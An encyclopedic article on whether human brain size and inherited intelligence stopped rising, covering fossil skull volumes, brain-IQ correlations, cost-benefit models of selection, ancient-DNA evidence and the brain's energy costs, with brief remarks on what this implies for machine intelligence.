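# Why human intelligence may have stopped rising, and whether the reasons apply to machines

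## What is meant by a plateau in human intelligence

The human brain is about three times as large as that of *Australopithecus*, a group of small, upright-walking relatives of our ancestors that lived in Africa some three million years ago. The growth later stopped or slowed, and brains may have shrunk in the last ten thousand years. Biologists have proposed several reasons: the energy a large brain uses, the width of the birth canal, the physics of nerve cells, harm to other traits, and benefits that shrink as intelligence rises. Some researchers deny that there was a stop. The question also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. If human minds stopped improving because further intelligence is of little use, smarter machines may gain little from it too, but the human level is a poor guide to what machines could reach if the reason is that brains take a lot of energy to grow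 and maintain.

A plateau, in this debate, is a level at which a trait has stopped rising over generations. People who speak of a plateau in human intelligence may have any of these claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another:

- Brain size stopped rising.
- Inherited mental ability stopped rising.
- No human mind could be much better than the minds that exist.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Brains could stay the same size while their wiring improved. Average ability could stay level for fifty thousand years because cleverer people left no more children than others did, even if a much better human mind were possible. The evidence also differs, since skulls bear on brain size, while DNA and test scores bear on inherited ability. The upper limit of a human brain's ability is largely a question about neurons and energy. Hofman (2014), for example, asks in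 *Evolution of the human brain* whether physical limits constrain the brain.

### The growth of the brain

Brain tissue does not fossilise, so researchers estimate the brain size of extinct species from endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, puts this volume at about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, close to the figure for living great apes, and about 1,350 to 1,500 in *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives roughly 500 to 750 for *Homo habilis* and similar early members of our genus, and roughly 900 to 1,150 for most populations of *Homo erectus*. Part of the early growth accompanied an increase in body size, but Mahon writes that over the last 500,000 years brains grew more independently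 of body weight.

Brain size rose unevenly, and not in every lineage. Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, reports that brains grew from around 350 millilitres seven million years ago to a peak mean of 1,499 millilitres in the late Old Stone Age, with repeated stretches of no change. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago with a brain of about 430 millilitres. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, found that average brain size fell over the last 10,000 years by more than changes in body size would predict.

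Endocranial volume is a measure of size only. It gives no count of neurons and no record of how they connected.

### Intelligence, g and IQ

Psychologists measure intelligence in living people with tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning, speed and other abilities. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, they have repeatedly found that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. General intelligence, or *g*, is the name for what the tests have in common. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that when people of widely differing ability take a varied set of tests, *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. The statistical finding is solid, but nobody knows what causes it.

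An IQ is a combined score on a set of such tests. Test makers scale it so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the mean. About one person in 700 scores 145 or more, at least three standard deviations above the mean, so a plateau in the average does not limit how high individuals can score.

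Average IQ cannot show whether a population has changed, because the mean is always set to 100. To detect a change, one has to compare successive generations on the same questions. James Flynn did this and found that scores rose through the middle decades of the twentieth century. Deary and colleagues write that the cause of this "Flynn effect" is still mysterious. But two or three generations are far too few for natural selection to have produced a large rise, so the effect does not affect the claim about inherited ability.

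Inherited ability is the part of intelligence that depends on genes. Across studies of people of all ages, genetic differences account for about half of the variation in test scores. That figure describes differences among people in the same population, and the population's average can rise or fall over millennia whether the figure is high or low. To track the average over time, geneticists use polygenic scores, which add up many gene variants, each weighted by its measured association with a trait. They can compute these scores for ancient skeletons as well as for living people.

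### How well brain size predicts IQ

Skulls can't settle the history of human intelligence, because brain size only weakly predicts intelligence. The first study to use MRI scans, on 40 college students in 1991, found a correlation between brain volume and intelligence of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Larger studies found weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 for healthy participants. At that correlation, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average will, on average, have an IQ 3.6 points higher.

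Earlier meta-analyses put the correlation at 0.33 in 2005, 0.24 in 2015 and 0.31 in 2017, when Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued that the best tests would show about 0.40. Much of the disagreement came from choices about which samples to include and whether to correct each result for a narrow range of ability among the participants. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore calculated estimates for 432 defensible combinations of these choices. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were 0.26 or lower. Better tests gave stronger correlations, so a reader who trusts only the best measures could defend a figure in the low 0.30s. But they also found signs that weak results had tended to go unpublished, which would inflate the estimates. Even at 0.34, their figure for all ages under conditions like those Gignac and Bates preferred, other factors would account for almost nine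 tenths of the variation.

In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2018), Nave, Jung and colleagues avoided the problem of selective publication by registering their analysis in advance. Among 13,608 British adults, the correlation between brain volume and test score was 0.19 after allowing for age, sex, height and ancestry, or up to 0.25 after also correcting for the unreliability of the two-minute test. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, about two IQ points.

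That slope would predict a difference of only 19 IQ points from the 900 cubic centimetres between *Australopithecus* and a modern human, far less than the actual difference in intelligence. A slope measured among healthy people of one species may not hold between species, but the result suggests that much besides volume changed along the way. Comparing men and women also suggests that volume isn't the only factor. Men's brains are considerably larger on average, yet Nave and colleagues found only small sex differences in test scores.

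A weak correlation can still reflect a real cause, but choice of partner can also link traits that have no effect on each other. People with high IQs tend to choose taller partners, for example, which can link height and IQ over generations. Comparisons between siblings help test for a causal effect, because chance decides which of a parent's gene variants each child receives. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) compared members of the same family and found that those with larger brains tended to score higher. After correction for measurement error, the correlation was 0.18 for brain volume among 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference among 2,698.

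Evidence from gene variants is similar. If larger brains raise intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should raise IQ, but variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) describes a 2020 test of this. All 24 of the variants most strongly tied to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction as volume. Of the 243 most strongly tied to IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction as IQ, when chance alone would give about half. The first result weakened once larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris think brain volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

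So brain size, or something close to it, probably affects intelligence, and even a small effect can matter a great deal when selection acts on it for a hundred thousand generations. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that selection for general intelligence enlarged the brain. But genes can also raise IQ in many ways that don't involve brain size, and one of these may be by changing the brain's wiring. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, a study of nearly 39,000 people, found that some measures of the connections between brain regions are related to *g* about as strongly as brain size is. A halt in brain growth is therefore weak evidence that inherited ability stopped rising, and the recent shrinkage is weak evidence that it declined.

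### Where a trait stops rising

In biology, fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring. As long as individuals with more of a trait have higher fitness, directional selection raises the trait's average over the generations. Stabilizing selection keeps the average where it is, because individuals near it have more surviving offspring than those on either side.

One kind of selection can give way to the other. Suppose that more intelligence raises fitness in some ways and lowers it in others. Intelligence rises as long as the next small increase would raise fitness more than it lowers it. It stops rising when the two effects are equal, because any further increase would lower fitness overall.

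Formal models of brain evolution weigh the advantages of a larger brain against its disadvantages. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2018) assumes that larger brains need more calories, make birth harder, take longer to develop and are harder to organise, but hold more useful knowledge about food, predators, tools and mates. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006), males invent and copy strategies for winning mates. Brains and cognitive abilities grow until a "saturation phase", when the disadvantages of a large brain prevent further growth. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, the energy a brain needs is also one reason why animals whose surroundings seem to favour intelligence do not always have large brains.

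We cannot tell from a plateau alone whether the costs or the benefits of intelligence caused it. To see why this matters, let *x* be the amount of intelligence and let each unit cost *c*, for a total cost of *c*·*x*. Then consider two possible benefit curves. The first, 10·ln(*x*), rises ever more slowly but never stops. The second, 10·(1 − e^(−*x*)), rises quickly and then flattens out just under 10.

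The marginal benefit on the logarithmic curve is 10/*x*. It equals *c* when *x* = 10/*c*. On the flattening curve the marginal benefit is 10·e^(−*x*), which equals *c* when *x* = ln(10/*c*). Now let the unit cost fall from 1 to 0.1:

| Benefit curve | Unit cost *c* | Best *x* | Benefit at best *x* | Total cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·ln(*x*) | 1 | 10 | 23.0 | 10 | 13.0 |
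| 10·ln(*x*) | 0.1 | 100 | 46.1 | 10 | 36.1 |
| 10·(1 − e^(−*x*)) | 1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 10·(1 − e^(−*x*)) | 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 9.4 |

At a unit cost of 1, both traits have stopped rising, because one more unit of either would add about as much cost as benefit. Lowering the unit cost then raises the benefit by about 23 units on the logarithmic curve, from about 23 to about 46, but by only 0.9 on the flattening curve, from 9 to 9.9. Cost was limiting the trait on the logarithmic curve, while the flattening curve had almost no benefit left to gain. The same plateau can therefore come from steep costs or from flat benefits, and only steep costs suggest that a mind freed of them would gain much.

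The marginal return falls on both curves, so evidence that each step in intelligence brings a smaller reward than the last is not enough to show that the rewards level off.

Two complications arise when *x* stands for brain size. First, brain size affects the number of offspring through ability, so the return could be flat either because larger brains add little ability or because greater ability adds few offspring. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed this distinction in *New report*, a post announcing a longer paper. He read the growth of the hominin brain as evidence that the marginal fitness return to brain size had been increasing, presumably because brains had become better wired, and not as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size. The paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), proposed that people who argue over such evidence should write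 down their return curves, so that it is clear which observations would count against each position. Second, evolution's benefit is surviving offspring, and a level of intelligence that maximised offspring among hunter-gatherers need not be the most useful level for science or business.

Everything so far assumes that the trait had reached its optimum, but it may not have. Selection takes time, and the optimum can move while a population is still climbing towards it. Gavrilets and Vose found that large brains reduced survival in their model, and they argue that this would favour ways of reducing the drawbacks of large brains, such as postponing much of their growth until after birth. In the calculation, this lowers *c* and raises the best *x*. Fossils give the idea some support. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*,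 found that relative brain size rose faster in later species than in earlier ones, whereas the growth of a trait nearing its optimum would be expected to slow down. The shrinkage that Hawks describes is harder to explain this way, unless brains were becoming more efficient as they became smaller. If human intelligence was still rising, its present level reflects how long selection has had to work, and we can't infer from it that the drawbacks of greater intelligence rise steeply or that the benefits level off.

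## The view that there is no plateau

One argument that human intelligence had not finished rising relies on the pace of evolution rather than on fossil evidence. A species can build a civilisation once it is intelligent enough, and civilisations develop far faster than species evolve. The first species to cross that threshold will therefore have cities and laboratories within a few thousand years, while its brain will have changed little. Its intelligence will still be close to the minimum needed for civilisation, which is unlikely to be the highest level possible.

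According to the Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?*, getting from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees took about 50 million years and major changes in structure, while getting from there to human brains took only about 5 million years and minor changes. The post argues that such a fast and gradual process was unlikely to end exactly when farming began, some 12,000 years ago, and treats the time since then as too short for noticeable evolution.

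The argument depends on people having begun to build civilisation soon after they became able to, which the history of farming makes doubtful. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) recounts how modern humans spread from Africa across the world over the last 50,000 years, and how populations in different regions then took up farming independently within roughly the past ten thousand years. If rising intelligence had triggered farming, these separated populations would have had to reach the threshold at nearly the same time by coincidence. More probably, their common ancestors were already clever enough to farm, and something else, perhaps the ice-age climate, prevented them. Intelligence could then have reached a plateau above the threshold long before farming began. So the threshold argument explains our present level of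 intelligence without a ceiling, but it doesn't show whether selection was still pushing intelligence upwards.

### Growth and stasis in the skulls

If brains were still growing when farming began, the later part of the fossil record should show growth, and in most analyses it does. Püschel and colleagues compiled 285 hominin skulls to test whether brains grew within species or only when one species gave way to another. They matched each skull with a body mass and a date, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times to allow for errors in the masses, the dates and the family tree. Relative to body size, brains grew within species, and the formation of new species had no detectable effect of its own. This contradicts the older view that species hardly changed for long periods between brief jumps. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which 64% to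 88% of the growth occurred within lineages.

But Püschel and colleagues fitted a single trend to each species, and a trend for the whole of *Homo sapiens* can slope upwards even if growth stopped in the last 50,000 years.

Another way to look for a halt is to follow one lineage through time. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls covering 3.2 million years, leaving out the small-brained *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. For every pair of dates, it divided the difference in brain size by the number of generations between them. Under a steady trend, this rate is the same over short and long intervals. Under stasis, meaning no net change, the rate is inversely proportional to the interval, because the differences don't accumulate. Under random change, the rate also falls as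 the interval grows, but more slowly than under stasis.

He found four phases:

- little or no change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago
- little or no change from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago
- growth from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago, followed by a slight fall

By 700,000 years ago, brain size in human ancestors had been level for 800,000 years, but it soon began to increase again. A long plateau is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit.

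The phases depend on how finely one divides time. Gingerich grouped the skulls into 100,000-year steps, about the uncertainty in their dates. With 50,000-year steps, the two growth phases look like random change. With 200,000-year steps, growth stays directional and the halts look random. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that a weak but persistent pressure would produce this pattern, because short-term fluctuations hide it at fine scales and average out at coarse ones. Still, 100,000-year steps are too coarse to show whether growth had already stopped 30,000 or 50,000 years ago.

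Hubbe and Harvati (2026) challenge the idea of a long climb more directly in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus* Homo. They sorted 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls into a time sequence of groups and compared six models of how the braincase had changed. In the first model, selection pushes steadily in one direction. In the second, changes are random. The third and fourth are versions of stasis, which hold the trait near a fixed value. The fifth moves the trait towards an optimum, and the sixth has long periods without change, separated by a rapid shift. The table gives each model's share of the support, after a penalty for complexity. The fifth and sixth models received none.

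| Lineage and trait | Steady selection | Random change | Stasis | Strict stasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, main trend in shape | 0.036 | 0.961 | 0.003 | 0 |
| *Homo sapiens*, size | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.835 | 0 |
| Neanderthals, main trend in shape | 0.024 | 0.931 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Neanderthals, size | 0 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.883 |

If brains grew by chance, nothing was driving them upwards, and there is no halt to explain. But the evidence that they did is weak. Each lineage contains only five or six groups, and with so few points the penalty for complexity strongly affects which model is favoured. Without the penalty, steady selection fitted the main trends in shape better than its rivals. When Hubbe and Harvati dropped the earliest group from the Neanderthal lineage, or merged the Neanderthals into one group, the two models that had received no support became the best supported.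 They also measured the outside of the skull, which includes brow ridges and other bone that has little to do with the brain.

Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, calculated how much brain size could have changed by chance alone. Under random drift, the logarithm of brain size has a variance of *e*·*t*/*N*, where *e* measures the inherited variation available, *t* is the number of generations, and *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of people who breed. They used *e* = 0.009, *t* = 74,000 and *N* = 5,000, which gives a variance of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Drift would therefore typically have multiplied or divided brain size by about 1.4. The growth in Gingerich's series was 3.4 standard deviations from what drift predicts, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. Under a second model, which allows for new mutations, the growth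 was 2.1 standard deviations from the prediction, which would happen by chance about once in 50 times.

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and even less likely if, as Tattersall argues in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. But Hubbe and Harvati may be right that selection was not steady. Roseman and Auerbach favour the explanation that the optimal brain size changed and populations evolved towards it. If so, brain size stops rising when a population reaches the optimum, and rises again if the optimum increases. They also estimate that the average selection needed to triple the brain over the long run was so weak that the usual methods would probably miss it in a living population, so selection of that strength could be acting now undetected.

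### The dispute over shrinking brains

Researchers disagree about whether human brains shrank over the last 10,000 years. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres. In *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer writes that skeletons from every inhabited continent show a decline over the past 10,000 to 20,000 years. He thinks smaller bodies very likely explain some of it.

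In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues proposed a much later date for the decrease in human brain size, within the past 3,000 to 5,000 years. They used 985 published brain sizes, according to Discover's *Has there been a decrease in brain size among modern humans*. They suggested that people in large, cooperative societies could rely on shared knowledge and manage with smaller brains.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the skull data and found no fall in brain size. Villmoare's university, UNLV, explains that only 23 of the skulls came from the critical period, from places as far apart as England, China, Mali and Algeria. More than half of the collection came from the last 100 years. Farming and complex societies also arose at different times in different places, so a pooled sample can't show whether brains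 shrank when societies changed. Grabowski's university, LJMU, reports in *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size* that the two researchers found no reduction over any period since our species arose.

DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that their critics had used only parts of the data. They maintained that brains had shrunk but treated the timing and cause as open questions.

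The criticism most weakens the claim of a sudden fall 3,000 years ago, which rests on very few skulls. It weakens the older claim of a gradual decline less, because failing to find a change in a sparse sample is weak evidence that none took place. A gradual decline seems more likely than not, but it would matter little for intelligence. Based on the relationship between brain volume and intelligence that Nave and colleagues measured in British adults, losing 100 to 150 millilitres would lower the average by only two or three IQ points. Neither side reports that brains kept growing, so if intelligence was still rising in this period, something other than brain size caused it.

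### Selection in ancient DNA

DNA from ancient skeletons offers a way to look for such a rise. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the neighbouring Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 living people. The main difficulty is that gene variants become more or less common for many reasons besides selection. When farmers or herders moved into a region, for example, they brought their own variants with them. The method deals with this in stages:

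1. The researchers measure how closely each person is related to every other. For each variant, this predicts how common it should be in each place and period, given the migrations and mixing that took place.
2. They then test whether knowing when people lived improves the prediction. The model is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *s*·*t* + *g*, where *p* is the variant's frequency, *α* is a constant, *t* is time and *g* is the part that relatedness and drift can explain. The selection coefficient *s* measures a steady push in one direction. If the model fits significantly better with *s* than without it, they infer directional selection.
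3. For a trait such as height, they calculate a polygenic score for each ancient person, using effects measured in living people. They test whether the score changes with time by more than relatedness can explain.
4. They repeat this 100 times with the direction of each variant's effect flipped at random, which shows how large a trend can arise without selection on the trait. Two further tests use only the direction of each effect, or compare effects with selection coefficients across the genome.

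Height shows why the correction matters. Without it, the score for height had an overwhelmingly significant trend. With it, the trend disappeared.

The polygenic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 standard deviations per ten thousand years, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 ± 0.13, and the score for household income by 1.12 ± 0.12. Most of the selection happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend then approached zero. None of the tests for selection detected it for brain volume. These results are consistent with inherited ability rising while brain size did not. They also suggest that any shrinkage had causes other than genes for brain volume, though a weak polygenic score could have missed a small genetic change.

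The rise of 0.74 standard deviations is in the polygenic score, which predicts ability only weakly, so it does not amount to a gain of 11 IQ points. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, found a correlation of 0.22 between a score for cognitive performance and the core language ability of 350 children. At that correlation, a rise of 0.74 would predict a gain of 0.16 standard deviations in ability, or about 2.4 points on an IQ scale. The real genetic change could have been larger, since the scores capture only part of the genetic influence on ability.

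### How far to trust the result

The rise in the cognitive scores came from a very large number of tiny genetic changes, while the rise in the score for light skin came mostly from a few genes. Akbari and colleagues found that variants under strong selection contributed more than five times their expected share to blood, immune and inflammatory traits, but no more than their expected share to mental and psychiatric ones. They had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome to make the trends in test scores, income and schooling disappear.

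Many small effects pointing the same way could also come from a bias. If a variant is common in parts of Europe with good schools, it will seem to increase schooling even if it does nothing. If people in those areas also have more ancestry from later migrants, the polygenic score will rise over time without any selection. Akbari and colleagues ran two checks for this bias, both on years of schooling, the trait with the largest genetic studies.

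In the first check, the researchers recalculated the score with effects measured in East Asians, whose regional differences in ancestry are unrelated to those of ancient Europeans. The trend remained in all three tests, with probabilities of arising by chance that ranged from about 1 in 14,000 to less than 1 in 100 billion. The second check used family studies, which separate the effects of variants that parents pass on from the effects of those they don't. All three tests pointed the same way again, but the probabilities of a chance result were higher, at 1.5% to 2.9%. This is weak support, because the three tests overlap heavily and the researchers applied them to 34 traits. Still, the East Asian result is hard to explain as a bias in the European data. The case for test scores themselves is less direct and rests partly on their genetic overlap with schooling.

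It is much less clear what selection favoured. Most of the selection took place in societies without intelligence tests or household incomes in the modern sense, so the same variants may have mattered for some other reason. Akbari and colleagues found that variants linked to higher test scores, income and schooling overlap strongly with variants that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, and that the latter variants also spread over the period. Selection could have acted on metabolism and raised the cognitive scores as a side effect. They also split the genetic influences on schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, and found selection on both, with no significant difference between them.

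The result covers only West Eurasia. The method tests for a trend over time that remains after allowing for differences in ancestry, and it does not rank populations or compare the region with other parts of the world. Polygenic scores are also unreliable for comparing populations with different ancestry, as Casten and colleagues warn.

Casten and colleagues studied DNA from 3,244 ancient West Eurasians and also found that a genetic score for general cognition rose. But the part of the score that comes from DNA regions linked to language stayed flat for the past 20,000 years. These regions had changed rapidly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and before they split from the Neanderthals. So one mental ability may have reached a plateau while others were still rising.

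Colbran and colleagues looked for selection in 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 clear cases on single variants. Of these, 24 were in Europe, where their test was most sensitive, and none were in Africa or South Asia. Akbari and colleagues counted 479 in West Eurasia alone. Colbran and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their count for Europe and those of other studies to different thresholds for accepting a case, and they consider it unresolved how accurately weaker cases can be identified. Their samples from outside Europe are too small to show whether a rise like the one in West Eurasia happened elsewhere.

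Even if the West Eurasian rise was a rise in intelligence, it can't have continued at the same rate for 100,000 years, because at 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years the score would have changed by more than seven standard deviations. Akbari and colleagues make a similar argument about single variants. If selection had been as widespread and steady tens of thousands of years ago, many variants would now be universal in some populations and absent from others, but only a handful are. They conclude that selection must have changed over time, and suggest that new ways of life may have made it unusually intense in the last ten thousand years.

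In that case, inherited ability may have been level before farming and started to rise because farming raised the level that selection favoured. The threshold argument would then be wrong about the timing, since on that account civilisation began while ability was already rising and developed too fast for evolution to raise it further. The argument could still be right that human intelligence is far below what is possible.

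## The view that the brain reached its energy limit

If the human brain stopped growing, for good or for a few hundred thousand years, it may have reached the largest size our ancestors could feed. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Monkeys and apes use about 8% on their brains and most other mammals 3% to 4%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013). On this view, a larger brain would still have been useful, but our ancestors gained more by using the energy for bodily growth, survival or children.

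### The brain's energy budget

The brain's share is far higher in childhood. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined PET scans, which show how fast brain tissue takes up glucose, with MRI scans, which show the brain's volume. From these they calculated how much glucose the whole brain uses at each age and compared it with the energy needs of the body:

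| Age and sex | Share of resting energy | Share of all energy used in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Birth, boys | 52.5% | 35.4% |
| Birth, girls | 59.8% | 38.7% |
| Childhood peak, boys | 66.3% | 43.3% |
| Childhood peak, girls | 65.0% | 43.8% |

The brain's share of the body's energy use peaks at about four to five years of age. Researchers had expected the peak at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Kuzawa and Blair (2019) explain in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity* that it comes later because a gram of a young child's cortex takes up about twice as much glucose as a gram of an adult's. The main reason for this difference is probably that young children have many more synapses, the connections between neurons.

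As the brain's demand for energy rises after birth, children's weight gain slows in proportion, and it speeds up again as the demand falls. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), children grow at a pace more typical of reptiles than of mammals, and Kuzawa thinks this is because the brain leaves their bodies too little energy to grow faster.

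The glucose measurements came from only 29 children and 7 adults, but later studies of blood flow to the brain found a similar peak, so its timing is fairly secure. Whether the brain's demand slows growth is less certain. Kuzawa and colleagues compared averages at each age, and two averages that both change with age can match without one causing the other. Farkas and Jacquet (2023), in *Early life adversity jointly regulates body-mass index and working memory development*, followed about 15,000 individual American children between the ages of 6 and 11. Children whose working memory grew faster tended to have slower growth in body-mass index, even after adjusting for poverty and other hardships. But working memory is a very indirect measure of the brain's energy use, and these children were already past the age at which that use peaks.

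### Ways to pay for a larger brain

In 1995 the evidence suggested that humans and other large-brained mammals had resting metabolic rates no higher than their body size would predict. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, reasoned that some other organ must therefore use less energy to compensate for a large brain. They proposed the gut, which uses a lot of energy and is smaller in humans than expected for a primate of our size. An animal can manage with a small gut only if its food is easy to digest, so a better diet would have come first.

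*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested this on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. It compared brain and organ sizes after adjusting for fat-free body mass, because fat stores vary so much. In species with larger brains, neither the gut nor any other organ that uses a lot of energy was smaller. These species did have less fat, which *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011) took to be the typical trade-off in mammals. A possible reason is that fat and larger brains are alternative ways to avoid starvation, since an animal can either live off its reserves or use its intelligence to find food when there is little.

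This result shows that mammals don't generally meet the energy needs of large brains by shrinking their guts. It doesn't rule out that one lineage did so, and National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* leaves open whether humans are a special case. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* (Pruimboom, Raison and Muskiet, 2015) cites a counterexample in fish, a study in which guppies with larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

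*Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) looked for a trade-off between the brain and other tissues in humans. The researchers scanned 70 healthy women of South Asian ancestry, a group in which they expected the trade-off to be easier to see because organs and muscles are smaller on average. Their statistical model, designed to separate cause from correlation, estimated that more investment in the brain reduces investment in muscle and organs, with an effect of −0.41 and a 95% interval from −1.13 to 0.23. For fat the estimate was −0.56, with an interval from −2.46 to 2.28. Both intervals include zero, and the one for fat is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. The study also left out the gut, which moves during a scan and blurs the image, so the original hypothesis remains untested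 in living people.

Better measurements have since undermined the premise that humans have no extra energy available. In *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016) measured energy use by giving humans and apes water containing heavy isotopes and tracking how quickly the isotopes left their bodies. Adjusted for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, so the difference from chimpanzees would be enough to fuel an entire human brain, though it also has to support more frequent births. The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains* reported that Aiello praised the finding.

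Skeletons offer a way to date the change. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* reports that humans have a wider aorta for their body mass than chimpanzees and gorillas, which suggests their hearts pump more blood. The aorta leaves an impression on the spine in humans and Neanderthals but not in great apes, so Neanderthals may have had a large energy budget too.

Humans also had the highest percentage of body fat in Pontzer's comparison, although large-brained mammals tend to be lean. Upright walking may explain the exception. Pruimboom and colleagues argue that it lets people carry fat around the middle of the body with little disadvantage, and this fat can feed the brain when food runs out.

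Gut microbes may have helped change human metabolism. Mallott, Kuthyar and colleagues (2024), in *The primate gut microbiota contributes to interspecific differences in host metabolism*, raised mice without any microbes and then gave them those of humans, squirrel monkeys or macaques. Humans and squirrel monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than macaques do. After 60 days, the mice with microbes from the two large-brained species had eaten more but gained less weight than those with macaque microbes. They also had less body fat and more glucose in their blood, but their brains were no larger. The experiment shows that microbes can shift energy from storage to use, but three donor species are too few to show whether the shift is related to brain size, diet or some other difference. Mice with human microbes gained the least weight, so the microbes do not explain why humans are the fattest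 apes.

A faster metabolism requires more food. *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007) reports that primates with richer diets have larger brains for their size, and that humans rank highest on both. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, found that large increases in brain size were possible only in primates that ate more fruit. In his account, diet made this growth possible and life in larger groups made it worthwhile. Help with children also matters. In Medical Xpress' *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain* (2011), Karin Isler points out that ape mothers get no help and can raise only one offspring every five to eight years, whereas shared care lets humans have both huge brains and more frequent births.

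### Raw food and the hours in a day

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, asked how long a primate would have to eat each day to support a given brain on raw food. Their calculation has three steps:

1. For 11 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, they divided the energy each needs in a day by the hours it spends feeding. The result rises with body mass *M*, in kilograms, as 25.35·*M*^0.526 kilocalories an hour.
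2. The body needs 70·*M*^0.75 kilocalories a day, and the brain needs 6 more for every billion neurons.
3. With *N* billion neurons, the hours of feeding are therefore (70·*M*^0.75 + 6·*N*) / (25.35·*M*^0.526).

As apes get larger, their energy needs grow faster than the energy they can take in per hour of feeding, so a large ape has little time left to feed a large brain. A gorilla whose brain made up 2% of its weight, as ours does, would have 122 billion more neurons and need more than two extra hours of feeding a day. Gorillas already feed for about eight hours a day, and for up to ten in bad conditions.

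A person who weighs 70 kilograms and has 86 billion neurons needs about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and another 516 for the brain. Raw food would supply about 237 kilocalories an hour, so this person would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think this was not sustainable, and that *Homo erectus*, which would have had to eat for more than eight hours a day, already needed to cook. Cooked food is quicker to eat and yields more energy.

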